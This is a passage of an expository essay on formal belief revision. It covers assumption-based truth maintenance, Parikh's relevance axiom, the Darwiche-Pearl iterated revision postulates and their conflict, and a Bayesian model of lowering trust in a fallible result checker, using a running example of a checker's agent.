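### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

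Doyle's system represents one state of belief at a time. To compare the local correction with the deep one, the agent has to make one, relabel the nodes, undo it and make the other. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) avoids this by labeling each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, instead of with "in" or "out".

DeCoste (1991) lists four properties that a label must have:

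- It is consistent: it includes no set of assumptions already known to be contradictory.
- It is sound: the belief does hold under each set listed.
- It is complete: every set of assumptions under which the belief holds contains one of the sets listed.
- It is minimal: no set listed contains another.

Let s, r and m be assumptions, and let d be a premise. When the agent learns ¬a, the system records {s, r} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, and removes that set from every label.

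| Belief | Label before ¬a | Label after ¬a |
|---|---|---|
| a | {s, r} | none |
| b | {s} and {m} | {s} and {m} |
| c | {s} | {s} |
| d | the empty set | the empty set |

Because d's label contains the empty set, d holds under any assumptions, whereas a has no sets left in its label and holds under none. The agent now has two consistent combinations of assumptions that are as large as possible, {s, m} and {r, m}. A belief holds under a combination if its label includes a subset of that combination. The agent therefore believes b, c and d under {s, m}, which corresponds to the local correction, and b and d under {r, m}, which corresponds to the deep one. It can compare the two without relabelling anything, but de Kleer leaves the choice between them to the reasoning program rather than the system.

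The labels also show whether two supports for a belief are independent. Suppose the proof of b by hand uses c as a lemma. The proof then depends on both s and m, so it would add {s, m} to b's label. But the label already contains {s} and keeps only minimal sets, so it remains {s}. If the agent gives up s, it therefore loses b, even though it had two arguments for b.

De Kleer also saw less need for a consistent database. In his example, a program assumes A and C, and derives b from A, d from C, and e from both. It then finds that b and d cannot both be true. The nogood {A, C} leaves e without support, but b still holds under A and d under C. De Kleer argues that earlier systems required consistency because working out which data a contradiction affected took a lot of computation. With labels, the program can look this up.

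### What a belief base records

An agent with a belief base also drops derived beliefs when they lose their support, which explains how Hansson's two observers, Abe and Bob, could share a belief set and still revise differently. Abe believes independently that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy (q), while Bob infers it from her party's support (p) and p↔q. Suppose both stop believing p without coming to believe ¬p. Abe still believes q, but Bob loses it if he keeps p↔q. In Doyle's notation, Abe has the reason ({}, {}, q) and Bob has ({p}, {}, q).

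A base does not record why the agent holds the beliefs in it. Suppose Abe believes q because he read a letter from Ms Smith's office, and then learns that the letter was forged. If his base contains q but no mention of the letter, the news contradicts nothing in it, and he goes on believing q. Likewise, the base {s, a, b, c, d} could belong to an agent that worked through each result for itself, or to one that copied whatever the checker passed and kept no note of where the results came from. If both agents give up s, both keep b and c, although only the first has any reason to.

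The choice between bases and belief sets is therefore separate from the choice between the foundations theory and the coherence theory. Under the foundations theory, even the explicit beliefs in a base need justification, whereas a coherence theorist can use a base and keep each sentence in it until something conflicts with that sentence. The two choices are easy to confuse because justifications and bases developed together. Almeida and Casals see truth maintenance as anticipating both kernel contraction and the later work on bases.

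Revising a belief base can leave an agent at risk of losing everything in a later correction. *Rational Belief Revision* (Doyle 1991) discusses a method of revising finite bases, due to the computer scientist Bernhard Nebel, that sometimes replaces the whole base with a single new sentence. A later contraction may then discard that sentence and everything it contained.

### Foundations against coherence

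The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued against the foundations theory in *Change in View* (1986). According to Doyle, Harman relied on experiments in which people rarely remembered the reasons for their beliefs, and often kept a belief after its evidence had been destroyed. Harman concluded that people do not keep track of what justifies what, so they can't tell when new evidence undermines a belief's original basis. If they had to give up every belief whose reasons they could no longer state, they would lose much of what they know.

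Harman instead proposed a principle of conservatism, under which a person may go on believing something unless she has a special reason to stop. If only evidence against b counts as a special reason, the checker's agent may keep b after it learns that the checker is unsound. If the discovery that b came from an unsound checker also counts, the agent should give b up. But to do that it needs a record that b came from the checker, and Harman thought people lack records of this kind.

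Gärdenfors defended coherence on the grounds that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs" (quoted by Doyle) and that the benefits are far smaller. He argued that justifications are seldom withdrawn, so most beliefs that were once justified will stay justified. This is persuasive if each justification supports only a few beliefs. But one checker may have passed thousands of results, which would all lose their justification at once if the checker turned out to be unsound. Records of sources can be worth keeping for such cases, even if they are rare.

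Gärdenfors also argued that an agent with an entrenchment ordering does not need a separate record of reasons. In his example, someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then gives up the belief about the rain. If Oscar wears a hat only when it rains, the ordering can be such that the belief about the hat goes too. If he wears it in any weather, a different ordering preserves the belief. Gärdenfors considered using this to define a reason, following a proposal by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Suppose an agent believes both x and y. Then

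x is a reason for y if and only if (x∨y) ≤ x.

In other words, x is a reason for y if the agent would lose y by giving up x. Under the original arrangement of worlds for the deep revision, s and s∨b both have rank 1, so s is a reason for b. Under the altered arrangement at the start of this section, s still has rank 1 but s∨b has rank 2, so s is not a reason for b, even though the agent's evidence is the same. The definition therefore describes what the agent would give up, and it can guide a correction only if whoever set up the ordering already knew that b depended on s.

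#### Doyle's reply

Doyle accepts that his system is a poor model of human psychology, but points out that most artificial intelligence researchers want useful programs rather than accurate models of people. He also distinguishes recording the reasons for beliefs from following them. A later system he designed with Michael Wellman consults these recorded reasons only when that seems convenient, so it can hold beliefs that lack a complete argument.

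Against Harman, he shows that a system based on reasons can imitate conservatism. The first time the agent comes to believe b, it adds

({}, {"b has been directly challenged"}, b).

This makes b an assumption in its own right. When s goes out, b stays in until someone challenges it directly. Doyle concludes that the two theories differ less than their defenders suppose. He is right that one system can follow either policy, but the user still has to choose between them. An agent that learns the checker is unsound keeps b if it has the extra reason and loses b otherwise. The designer could also treat this discovery as a challenge to everything the checker passed, but that again requires a record of what it passed.

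He also finds faults in the attempt to derive reasons from entrenchment. Under Spohn's definition, x can be a reason for y, y for z, and z for x, so the definition does not trace beliefs back to any foundation, as Gärdenfors himself had noticed. The definition also fails when a belief has several independent reasons, and the better supported the belief is, the less likely anything is to count as a reason for it. Suppose the agent believes b because of both the checker and the proof by hand. If it gives up either s or m, it keeps b because of the other, so neither counts as a reason for b.

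### The cost of keeping reasons

Doyle objects that Gärdenfors never compared how much computation the two approaches require. If every reason has an empty outlist, updating the labels takes time that grows at most with the cube of the number of beliefs involved, and usually much less. If some outlists are not empty, a typical system may need exponential time.

Entrenchment orderings do not obviously take less storage or computation than reasons. Gärdenfors and Makinson's representation can be exponentially larger than the belief base. The AGM theory also has no rule for how the ordering should change after a revision, so how much work updating it would take is unknown. Doyle argues that if the ordering really contained all the information in the agent's reasons, updating it would take roughly as much work as updating the reasons. He admits that he has no precise analysis, but his argument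 is a problem for Gärdenfors, since an ordering that takes much less work to maintain than the reasons probably leaves some of them out.

Reasons are also easier to add than positions in an ordering. When the agent derives something new, it adds one reason for that inference, whereas in an ordering it would have to rank the new belief against all the others. Doyle notes that people rank beliefs by several criteria, such as recency, specificity, probability and the authority of the source. These criteria are often incomplete and may conflict. In his 1991 paper, Doyle proved that no method of combining such partial preferences satisfies all the conditions one would want, a result closely related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

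Stored reasons can also save work. De Kleer gives a puzzle with three unknowns, each either 0 or 1, and a slow calculation to perform on each. A program that tries all eight combinations separately performs 24 slow calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which always undoes the most recent choice first, performs 14. De Kleer points out that eight of the 14 are easily avoided, which leaves six, one for each value of each unknown. The checker's agent saves work in a similar way if the auditor withdraws the report. The agent deletes the reason for u, s comes back in, and the system restores the results from the stored reasons without running the checker again.

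De Kleer's labels can become very large, however. If a theorem depends on ten lemmas, and each lemma has two independent supports, the theorem holds under 2¹⁰ minimal sets of assumptions, and its label contains all 1,024. An agent worried about only one checker could store much less, such as whether each result has an argument that doesn't use the checker. It would then know what to withdraw if the checker proved unsound, but not if another source did.

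### When the new information contradicts nothing

Pollock and Gillies argue in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that the AGM theory cannot be repaired by adding to it, because an agent's beliefs and the logical relations between them are not enough to determine how the agent should revise those beliefs.

Their argument depends on two ways of defeating an inference. Suppose someone infers that an object is red because it looks red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the object is not red. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that its looking red does not show that it is red, such as a red light shining on it. The red light is not evidence that the object is another colour, since red things also look red in red light.

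The counterexample rebuts a, but the discovery that the checker is unsound only undercuts b and c. Suppose an agent observes that the checker passed b and infers b from this, without ever forming a belief about the checker itself. It then learns that the checker passes everything, true or false. This is consistent with both b and the observation, so Vacuity requires the agent to add the new information and keep all its old beliefs, including b, even though it has lost its only reason for believing b.

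Even if the agent's beliefs had included s, so that the news contradicted something, the agent would have to give up s but could still keep b, as the altered spheres show. Gärdenfors's assumption that the agent has already decided to accept the new sentence doesn't help either, because the agent does accept it here, and the problem is what happens to b afterwards.

Pollock and Gillies propose representing an agent's state as an inference graph, which records its perceptions, the conclusions it drew from them, and which conclusions defeat which inferences. The agent revises by adding a whole argument to the graph rather than a single sentence. The graph includes defeated conclusions because they can still affect what else the agent should believe. Suppose that Smith and Jones are equally trustworthy and each calls the other a liar. A listener should believe neither accusation. If Smith then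 says that it is raining, the listener should not believe that either, because Jones's accusation against him is unresolved. A list of the listener's beliefs would leave out that accusation.

The graph also records how strong each argument is. In Pollock's theory, an argument is only as strong as its weakest step or premise, and a conclusion is as well justified as its strongest undefeated argument makes it. Suppose the checker supports b to degree 0.9, the proof by hand supports it to degree 0.7, and the agent infers a further result e from b by a step of strength 0.8. The agent is justified in believing b to degree 0.9 and e to degree 0.8. A rumour of strength 0.4 that the checker is unsound is too weak to defeat the inference from the checker's verdict. A report of strength 0.95 does defeat it, and the agent still believes b and e, but only to degree 0.7. In Doyle's system, both would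 have stayed in, and the agent would have had no sign that they had become easier to overturn.

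## Protecting unrelated beliefs, now and in later revisions

An agent that learns that result a is false has no reason to change its mind about when the library closes, but the AGM postulates do not protect that belief. They allow amnesic revision. Severe withdrawal even forces an agent to lose some beliefs when it gives up unrelated ones, because it satisfies Expulsiveness.

An AGM agent can also come to believe the negation of an unrelated belief, which is worse than forgetting it. Suppose the agent believes only a, a mathematical result, and d, that the library closes at six, and gives up a by maxichoice contraction. A blog post, The Informational Turn's *Respecting Relevance in Belief Change*, points out that such a contraction can leave the agent with only an equivalence, here a↔d. If the agent then adds ¬a because of a counterexample, it concludes that the library does not close at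 six. *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) confirms that some AGM revisions behave in this way.

### Splitting a belief set

Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, proposed an axiom to prevent this. He observes that he has beliefs about where his children are, the health of his teeth and an election in India. If he is wrong about the children, he should not change his mind about the election, because the two subjects are unrelated.

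To make this exact, he divides the simplest sentences of the agent's language, such as s and a, into two groups, L1 and L2. These sentences are called letters. A belief set K splits between L1 and L2 if K = Cn({x, y}) for some sentence x that uses only letters from L1 and some sentence y that uses only letters from L2. The definition for more than two groups is similar. For example, if the letters are p, q, r and t, then K = Cn({p∧(q∨r)}) splits between {p}, {q, r} and {t}. The agent believes p, believes q∨r, and has no opinion about t. The letters q and r must be in the same group because the agent believes that at least one of them is true without knowing which.

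Parikh's splitting theorem states that every belief set has exactly one finest splitting, which refines all its other splittings. His proof uses a test that is also useful for checking examples. Take two worlds in which K is true, and build a third by copying the letters in L1 from one and the letters in L2 from the other. K splits between L1 and L2 if and only if K is true in every world built this way. In the example, q and r fail the test because taking q from a world where only r is true, and r from a world where only q is true, produces a world where both are false. Parikh proved the theorem for languages with finitely many letters, and Kourousias and Makinson (2007), in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change*, extended it to infinitely many.

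His axiom (P) then applies to any belief set that splits. Suppose K = Cn({x, y}), with x in L1 and y in L2, and suppose the new sentence p is in L1. Then

K*p = (Cn({x}) *′ p) + y,

where *′ is a revision operation for L1 alone. The agent revises its beliefs about the subject of the report and adds its other beliefs back unchanged.

This rules out amnesic revision. If K = Cn({a, d}) and the agent learns ¬a, (P) requires the result to be Cn({¬a, d}), while the amnesic agent is left with Cn({¬a}). Parikh also derives from (P) that two reports about separate subjects must have the same effect in either order. The amnesic agent violates this too. It forgets d if it receives confirmation of d and then a report of ¬a, but it ends up believing both if the reports arrive in the opposite order.

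Parikh showed that (P) is consistent with the six basic postulates for revision, but left out the two supplementary ones, which he doubted. Aravanis and colleagues report a later proof that (P) is consistent with all eight. They also distinguish a weak and a strong reading of the axiom. On both readings, the agent's beliefs about other subjects stay as they are. Only the weak reading allows those beliefs to influence how the agent revises the affected part, but this difference does not matter for the checker.

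#### How far the protection reaches

Axiom (P) does not protect beliefs within the part of the belief set that the report concerns. The procedure Parikh uses to prove the axiom consistent discards all the old beliefs there. For example, if K = Cn({p, q∨r, t}) and the agent learns ¬p∧¬q, the report affects the parts {p} and {q, r}, so the procedure keeps only t from K. The agent loses q∨r, although q∨r is compatible with the report and, combined with it, implies r. Parikh notes that one could use a better revision method within the affected parts.

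A single belief that connects two subjects can also remove the protection. Delgrande and Peppas (2018), in *Incorporating Relevance in Epistemic States in Belief Revision*, describe someone who believes that Daphne has a Honda or an iPhone. That person's beliefs about Daphne's car and Daphne's phone then do not split, so (P) does not protect the beliefs about the phone when the person learns something about the car. Delgrande and Peppas suspect that in a rich enough language no two subjects split. For example, anyone who can infer that Plato is not a bird must have some vocabulary that connects Plato to a particular bird in Canada, even though the two seem unrelated.

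### What the axiom does to the checker

The checker's agent has the opposite problem, because its beliefs split too easily. Its belief set K = Cn(B) = Cn({s, a, b, c, d}) is true in only one of the 32 worlds. Mixing that world with itself gives the same world, so K passes Parikh's test for every division of the letters, and its finest splitting is {s}, {a}, {b}, {c} and {d}.

To apply (P) to the report ¬a, let L1 = {a}, so that x is a and y is s∧b∧c∧d. The only consistent belief set in L1 that contains ¬a is the one generated by ¬a. So

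K*¬a = Cn({¬a}) + (s∧b∧c∧d) = Cn({¬a, s, b, c, d}).

This is the local correction, and (P) allows no other. The new belief set also splits into single letters, so the agent must keep s again if it next learns ¬b, and again if it then learns ¬c. It then believes that all three results the checker passed are false and that the checker is sound. A single report of all three errors has the same effect, because ¬a∧¬b∧¬c does not contain the letter s.

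The axiom gives equally bad results in the other direction. If an auditor reports that the checker is unsound, (P) requires the agent to keep a, b and c, since ¬s contains none of their letters. The AGM postulates alone allow the agent to keep these results after they have lost their only support, but don't require it.

The axiom goes wrong because closing the base under consequence erases the link between the checker and its results. The conditional s→a is still in K, but it follows from a alone, so one can generate K without it. If the agent had no opinion about the checker, the link would survive. The set Cn({s→a, s→b, s→c, d}) splits only into {s, a, b, c} and {d}, so (P) would protect only the belief about the library. The agent's belief that the checker is sound therefore shields the checker from evidence against it.

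Delgrande and Peppas found the same fault in a simpler case. An agent believes that Alice and Bob were both at a party, then learns that Alice stayed at home. The agent should now doubt that Bob went if the two are a couple who always go out together, but not if they are strangers. However, "Alice was there if and only if Bob was" follows from the initial belief that both were there, so the agent's initial belief set is the same in either case, and (P) requires the agent to keep believing that Bob went.

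#### Choosing different letters

Parikh describes a case of this kind. His children Vikram and Uma have gone to the cinema together, and he believes neither is home yet. If his letters are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", and he then finds Uma at home, (P) requires him to go on believing Vikram is out. He suggests using "Uma is home" and "both are home or neither is" as the letters instead. With these letters, he keeps the belief that they are together and concludes Vikram is home too.

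Which beliefs count as unrelated therefore depends on which sentences one treats as simple. *Propositional Relevance through Letter-Sharing* (Makinson, 2009) proves that this is a general feature of Parikh's notion of relevance. Replacing a sentence with a logically equivalent one does not change what is relevant, but switching to another set of letters that expresses exactly the same things can change it.

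The same trick does not work well for the checker. The agent must be able to recover the old letters from the new ones. It cannot recover b from s and the conditional s→b, because when s is false the conditional is true whether or not b is. It could recover b from s and the equivalence s↔b, but the equivalence is too strong. An agent that used s↔a, s↔b and s↔c as letters, and responded to ¬a by giving up s, would keep the other two equivalences and conclude that b and c are false, when it should only suspend judgement on them.

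### Recording what depends on what

Delgrande and Peppas conclude that nobody can read relevance off a belief set. They make it part of the agent's background knowledge, in the form of independence assertions. The assertion σ→→Y means that whenever the agent believes σ, its beliefs about the letters in Y are independent of its beliefs about all other letters. Suppose the agent accepts this assertion, believes σ, and learns a sentence p that is in the vocabulary Y and contradicts K. Then

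K*p = (K*p)_Y + K_Z,

where Z contains all the letters outside Y, and the subscripts restrict a belief set to the sentences in that vocabulary.

The checker's agent can assert that {s, a, b, c} is independent of {d} under all conditions. It must then keep d when it learns ¬a, and its ranking of worlds determines whether the correction is local or deep. Delgrande and Peppas also proved that the weak reading of (P) is equivalent to a set of independence assertions, one for each part of the finest splitting and each combination of parts. For the checker, these include the assertion that a is independent of s, which is false of an agent that accepted a only because the checker passed it.

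An assertion that two beliefs are unrelated can also hold only under a condition. If a fire alarm goes off, two neighbours who live within earshot will probably both telephone. If there is no alarm, a call from one doesn't make a call from the other any more or less likely. The checker's agent might likewise treat the results as separate questions once it believes the checker is unsound.

Someone has to supply these assertions. Delgrande and Peppas suggest taking them from knowledge of the subject, from a causal model, or from how a belief base is written. The assertions record what is irrelevant rather than what is relevant because an omission then does less harm, since it only leaves the agent with less guidance. For the checker, though, an omission would still leave d as exposed as it was under the plain AGM postulates.

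*Generalizing Parikh's Criterion for Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Aravanis 2023) defines relevance between individual sentences, so the idea also applies to belief sets that do not split. This could help with Daphne's phone, but it can't restore the checker's link, because the agent that worked through every result for itself has the same belief set. Any test that takes only the belief set as input must treat the two agents alike.

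#### Relevance in a belief base

Wassermann and Hansson (1999) observe in *Local Change* that an agent uses only a small part of its beliefs at any one time. They therefore define a local consequence operator, which draws conclusions only from the part of the agent's belief base that is relevant to the matter at hand, and use it to define local versions of the belief change operations.

One simple way to find a relevant part is to follow shared letters, a method that Makinson traces to a 1997 thesis by Odinaldo Rodrigues. In the checker's base, {s, s→a, s→b, s→c, d}, the search from ¬a goes as follows:

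1. The report ¬a shares the letter a with s→a.
2. The sentence s→a shares the letter s with s, s→b and s→c.
3. None of these four sentences shares a letter with d.

The relevant part is therefore {s, s→a, s→b, s→c}. The agent can make either the local or the deep correction, and both leave d alone. For the agent with base {s, a, b, c, d}, the search from ¬a reaches a and stops. This is also correct, because that agent did not rely on the checker.

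Working locally also helps with contradictions. Suppose the agent has read two notices about the library and its base contains both d and ¬d. Under the ordinary operation Cn, it would be committed to every sentence. If it draws conclusions only from the sentences relevant to a, it can still reason about the checker and leave the contradiction about the library for later.

Makinson points out two defects in the method. First, a sentence that adds no information can create a link. If the base also contained the tautology (s→d)∨(d→s), the search would reach d. Second, a closed belief set contains tautologies that connect every letter with every other, so in such a set every sentence is relevant to every other, apart from tautologies and contradictions. Makinson proposes running the search through the finest splitting instead of the base as written. But the finest splitting of the checker's base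 consists of the five single letters, so this remedy erases the link again. The method works for the checker only because it depends on how the agent has written its base, and Makinson wants to remove that dependence. The agent must therefore write its base carefully and leave out sentences that add no information.

Kernel contraction gives a similar protection without a separate search. Aravanis proves in *Deductive belief change* that kernel change on belief bases respects Parikh's notion of relevance. For example, an agent that uses kernel contraction to give up *a* can remove only *s* and *s→a* from the checker's base.

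#### Confining a contradiction

In *An Inconsistency Tolerant Model for Belief Representation and Belief Revision*, Chopra and Parikh represent an agent's beliefs as a list of compartments, each with its own vocabulary and its own consistent theory. Unlike the parts of a splitting, the compartments may have overlapping vocabularies and theories that contradict one another. The agent answers questions using Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. This lets the agent register a conflict without having to accept every sentence.

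The checker's agent could use four compartments:

| Vocabulary | Beliefs |
|---|---|
| {s, a} | s and a |
| {s, b} | s and b |
| {s, c} | s and c |
| {d} | d |

Delgrande and Peppas describe two ways of revising such a structure. In the first, the agent revises each compartment by as much of the report as that compartment's vocabulary can express. In the second, it merges the compartments that share a letter with the report and revises the merged theory.

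When the report is ¬a, both methods change only the first compartment. Suppose the agent makes a deep correction there, so that the compartment contains ¬a and ¬s. The second and third compartments still contain s, so the agent's beliefs about the checker are contradictory. Because the compartments are separate, the agent can still answer questions about the library, but its doubt about the checker also doesn't reach the compartments that contain b and c, so it goes on believing both.

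A report of ¬s would reach all three compartments. Under the second method, the agent would merge them and could reconsider a, b and c together, but the merged theory is closed under consequence, so it no longer records which results came from the checker. The first method can also lose information. If the report is that a and d are not both true, the agent learns nothing, because no single compartment has the vocabulary to express any part of the report.

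### Repeated revision

After accepting ¬a, the agent needs a new ranking of worlds to respond to further reports, but AGM theory does not supply one. If the second report contradicts what the agent believes after the first, the AGM postulates constrain the second revision only as they would any single revision.

*Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2020) repeats an example from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. Someone meets a woman who seems both smart and rich. He then gets evidence that she is not smart, but still thinks she is rich. Finally, he learns that the evidence was wrong and that she is smart. The AGM postulates allow him to stop believing that she is rich when he learns this.

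Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates to prevent such results. In the table, p is the first report and q the second. A p-world is a world where p is true, and a ¬p-world is one where p is false.

| Postulate | Effect on beliefs | Effect on the ranking after learning p |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q implies p, learning p and then q leads to the same beliefs as learning q alone. | The p-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
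| DP2 | If q implies ¬p, learning p and then q leads to the same beliefs as learning q alone. | The ¬p-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
| DP3 | If the agent would believe p after learning q, it also believes p after learning p and then q. | A p-world that was nearer than some ¬p-world stays nearer. |
| DP4 | If the agent would not believe ¬p after learning q, it does not believe ¬p after learning p and then q. | A p-world that was at least as near as some ¬p-world stays at least as near. |

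#### Three ways to update a ranking

Many operations satisfy these four postulates. *Revision by Conditionals* names three popular ones, natural revision (Boutilier 1996), lexicographic revision (Nayak, Pagnucco and Peppas 2003) and restrained revision (Booth and Meyer 2006), and *Revision by Conditionals* (2020) defines all three by their effect on worlds. When the agent learns p:

- **Natural revision** moves the nearest p-worlds to the front and leaves everything else in its old order.
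- **Lexicographic revision** moves all p-worlds in front of all ¬p-worlds, and keeps the old order within each group.
- **Restrained revision** moves the nearest p-worlds to the front and otherwise keeps the old order, except that it breaks ties in favour of p-worlds.

Suppose the agent believes that the checker is sound (s) and has no opinion about a new result, g, which the checker has never seen. The two worlds where s is true are tied for nearest, and the two where s is false are tied behind them. The agent then proves g by hand. The table lists the worlds from nearest to farthest after each kind of revision. The last two columns show what the agent believes if it then learns that the checker is unsound, or if it then learns only that s and g are not both true.

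| Revision by g | New order of the worlds | After learning ¬s | After learning ¬(s∧g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | s∧g, then s∧¬g, then the two ¬s-worlds tied | no opinion on g | s and ¬g |
| Lexicographic | s∧g, then ¬s∧g, then s∧¬g, then ¬s∧¬g | g | ¬s and g |
| Restrained | s∧g, then s∧¬g, then ¬s∧g, then ¬s∧¬g | g | s and ¬g |

With natural revision, the agent loses its belief in g when it stops trusting the checker, although its proof of g did not involve the checker. Darwiche and Pearl give a similar example, in which an observer decides that a strange animal is a red bird, and an expert then tells her that it is not a bird. She should still believe that it is red. To guarantee this, Jin and Thielscher proposed a further postulate, Independence, which requires that if a p-world was at least as near as some ¬p-world, it becomes strictly nearer than that ¬p-world once the agent learns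 p. Lexicographic and restrained revision satisfy Independence, but natural revision does not.

Lexicographic and restrained revision differ in the last column. When the agent has to give up either its old trust in the checker or its recent proof, lexicographic revision keeps the proof because it is more recent, while restrained revision keeps the trust in the checker.

#### The adder and the multiplier

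In *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, Chandler and Booth (2025) discuss an objection to DP2 that they credit to Konieczny and Pino Pérez. A circuit contains an adder and a multiplier, and the agent doesn't know whether either works. It then learns that both work, and later that the multiplier does not. The agent should surely still believe that the adder works.

Let A mean that the adder works and M that the multiplier does. DP2 leads to the wrong answer in three steps:

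1. The first report is A∧M. The second, ¬M, implies that the first was false.
2. By DP2, the agent must therefore end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had learned only ¬M.
3. It originally had no opinion about the adder, and ¬M would not have given it one. So it no longer believes A.

At the start, all four worlds are tied in the ranking. After the first report, the world where both components work moves to the front, but DP2 keeps the other three tied. When the agent learns ¬M, the two remaining worlds are tied and the adder works in only one of them, so the agent no longer believes that the adder works. Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision all give this result because they all satisfy DP2.

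According to Chandler and Booth, Delgrande and Jin keep DP2 for single sentences and argue that the problem lies in how the first report is represented. The agent learned two things, A and M, so it should revise by the set {A, M} rather than the conjunction A∧M. Both revisions give the agent the same beliefs at first, but its later revisions can differ. The second report contradicts only one member of the set, so the agent has no reason to give up the other. Chandler and Booth find this plausible and construct operations for revising by sets.

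Learning the two facts in separate reports also works under lexicographic and restrained revision. Under natural revision, it works only if the agent learns about the adder first. If the agent learns about the multiplier first, the two worlds where the multiplier is broken stay equally plausible, and the agent again loses its belief in the adder.

### The conflict between the two sets of axioms

Axiom (P) gives the right answer about the adder. After the first report the agent's belief set is Cn({A, M}), which splits into {A} and {M}, so revising by ¬M must preserve A. DP2 requires the agent to give up A, so the two axioms contradict each other here. The conflict does not depend on the agent starting with no opinion.

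The checker's agent believes both a and d. Suppose someone tells it that a is false and that the library closes at six (¬a∧d), and later tells it that the library does not close at six (¬d). Since ¬d implies that the first report was false, DP2 gives the agent the beliefs it would have had after learning ¬d alone, which by (P) include a. But the agent believed ¬a after the first report, and (P) also requires that the later news about the library leave that belief unchanged. The agent therefore cannot satisfy both DP2 and (P). This argument uses only the independence of d from everything else, so replacing (P) with that one assertion does not remove the conflict with DP2.

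Aravanis and colleagues proved in 2020 that (P) conflicts with each of the four postulates separately. Their proof compares three worlds. The agent is wrong about only one subject in the first, only another, unrelated subject in the second, and both in the third. Under (P), the first two worlds are each nearer to the agent's beliefs than the third. Now suppose the agent comes to believe that the first world is the actual one. The third world differs from the first on one subject and the second differs on two, so the third must become nearer than the second. For each postulate, some report leads the agent to this belief, but the postulate forbids this change in order. The conflict with DP2 arises in every state whose belief set splits, while the conflicts with the other three arise only in some of these states.

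The conflict arises because (P) requires the agent to measure plausibility afresh from its current beliefs, while the Darwiche-Pearl postulates require it to preserve much of the ordering it formed around its old beliefs. Someone who keeps (P) must give up all four postulates as general rules, along with Independence, the three operations in the table above, and Wolfgang Spohn's method of revising numerical rankings. Someone who keeps the four postulates must give up (P) and therefore Dalal's operator, which measures the distance between two worlds by counting the letters on which they differ.

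Aravanis and colleagues suspect that the Darwiche-Pearl postulates cover too much. They argue that the examples of the smart, rich woman and the red bird concern relevance, since being smart has nothing to do with being rich, and that (P) handles both. They don't claim that (P) handles every case of repeated revision, and they suggest treating relevance and repetition as separate problems. The case for keeping DP2 unchanged is the weakest, because DP2 also makes the agent lose its belief in the adder, which nobody had challenged.

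But an agent that checks its results with a fallible process needs to remember past errors, and (P) prevents those errors from affecting how it treats new ones. The ranking that led to a local revision for ¬a made the agent blame the checker when it learned from a single report that a and b were both false. If the agent instead learns ¬a first and ¬b later, it still blames the checker after the second error, whether it updates its ranking by natural, lexicographic or restrained revision. Under (P), it could not blame the checker for the second error or any later one.

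## Lowering trust in the evaluator that let the error through

So far the agent has recorded its trust in the checker as a single sentence, s, which it either keeps or gives up. It therefore cannot trust the checker slightly less after one error and much less after three. If the agent records its trust as a probability instead, it can make these adjustments and also account for how often the checker has been right.

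### From a sentence to a probability

Suppose the checker is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable checker gives a wrong verdict 2% of the time, and an unreliable one 40% of the time. At first the agent gives the reliable state a probability of 0.9. The chance that any one verdict is right is then

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 ≈ 0.94.

Now the agent learns that a is false, and a is the first verdict that anyone has compared with the truth. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, weights each state by how likely it was to produce the error:

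P(reliable | error) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40) = 0.018 / 0.058 ≈ 0.31.

An unreliable checker is 20 times as likely to make an error as a reliable one, so a single error is enough to reverse the agent's opinion. The chance that another verdict is right falls to

0.31 × 0.98 + 0.69 × 0.60 ≈ 0.72.

This figure applies to each of b and c. The chance that both are right falls from 0.90 to 0.55. If the agent believes only what it considers at least 90% likely, it now suspends judgement on b and c, as it did when it gave up s. But it does not conclude that the checker is unreliable, because it gives that a probability of only 0.69.

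Suppose instead that the agent had already confirmed some of the checker's verdicts when it discovered the error. The next table shows how much difference this makes to "trust", the probability that the checker is reliable.

| Verdicts confirmed before the error | Trust before the error | Trust after the error | Chance that another verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
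| 10 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 49 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.98 |

After 49 confirmed verdicts, the error changes almost nothing. A reliable checker makes one error in 50 verdicts on average, so the agent should expect a record like this from one. The agent can keep b and c and treat a as an exception. The same error therefore warrants a local correction in the last row and a deep one in the first. AGM theory left the agent to rank s against s→a without specifying a basis for the ranking, and a track record is one possible basis.

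Each confirmed verdict multiplies the odds that the checker is reliable by 0.98/0.60, or about 1.63, and each error divides them by 20. About six confirmed verdicts therefore offset one error, whether they come before or after it.

These results depend on the two error rates. If an unreliable checker erred only 5% of the time, a first error would lower trust from 0.90 to 0.78 instead of 0.31, because a reliable checker would be almost as likely to make it. The agent also has to choose which verdicts to check without favouring the suspicious ones, because errors will be more common among those than among the rest.

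The model also assumes that the checker never changes. After 49 confirmed verdicts, it would take nine errors in a row to bring trust below one half. Long before the ninth, a sensible agent would suspect that the checker had broken or that someone had installed a new version. If so, the 49 verdicts would only be evidence about the checker as it was before the change. To notice this, an agent needs a model that allows for the checker changing.

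### How far the distrust spreads

Suppose a is a result in geometry, and the checker also handles arithmetic. Whether the agent should now doubt the arithmetic verdicts depends on whether the checker's reliability has the same cause in both fields. For example, the checker might use the same code for both, or separate code written by different programmers.

If one common state governs both fields, trust in arithmetic falls to 0.31 along with trust in geometry. If the states are separate, trust in arithmetic stays at 0.90. An agent that considers the two possibilities equally likely takes the average:

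0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.90 ≈ 0.61.

The chance that an arithmetic verdict is right falls from 0.94 to 0.83. The geometry error does not itself show whether the state is common, since it was equally likely either way. A second check, this time in arithmetic, does provide evidence about that:

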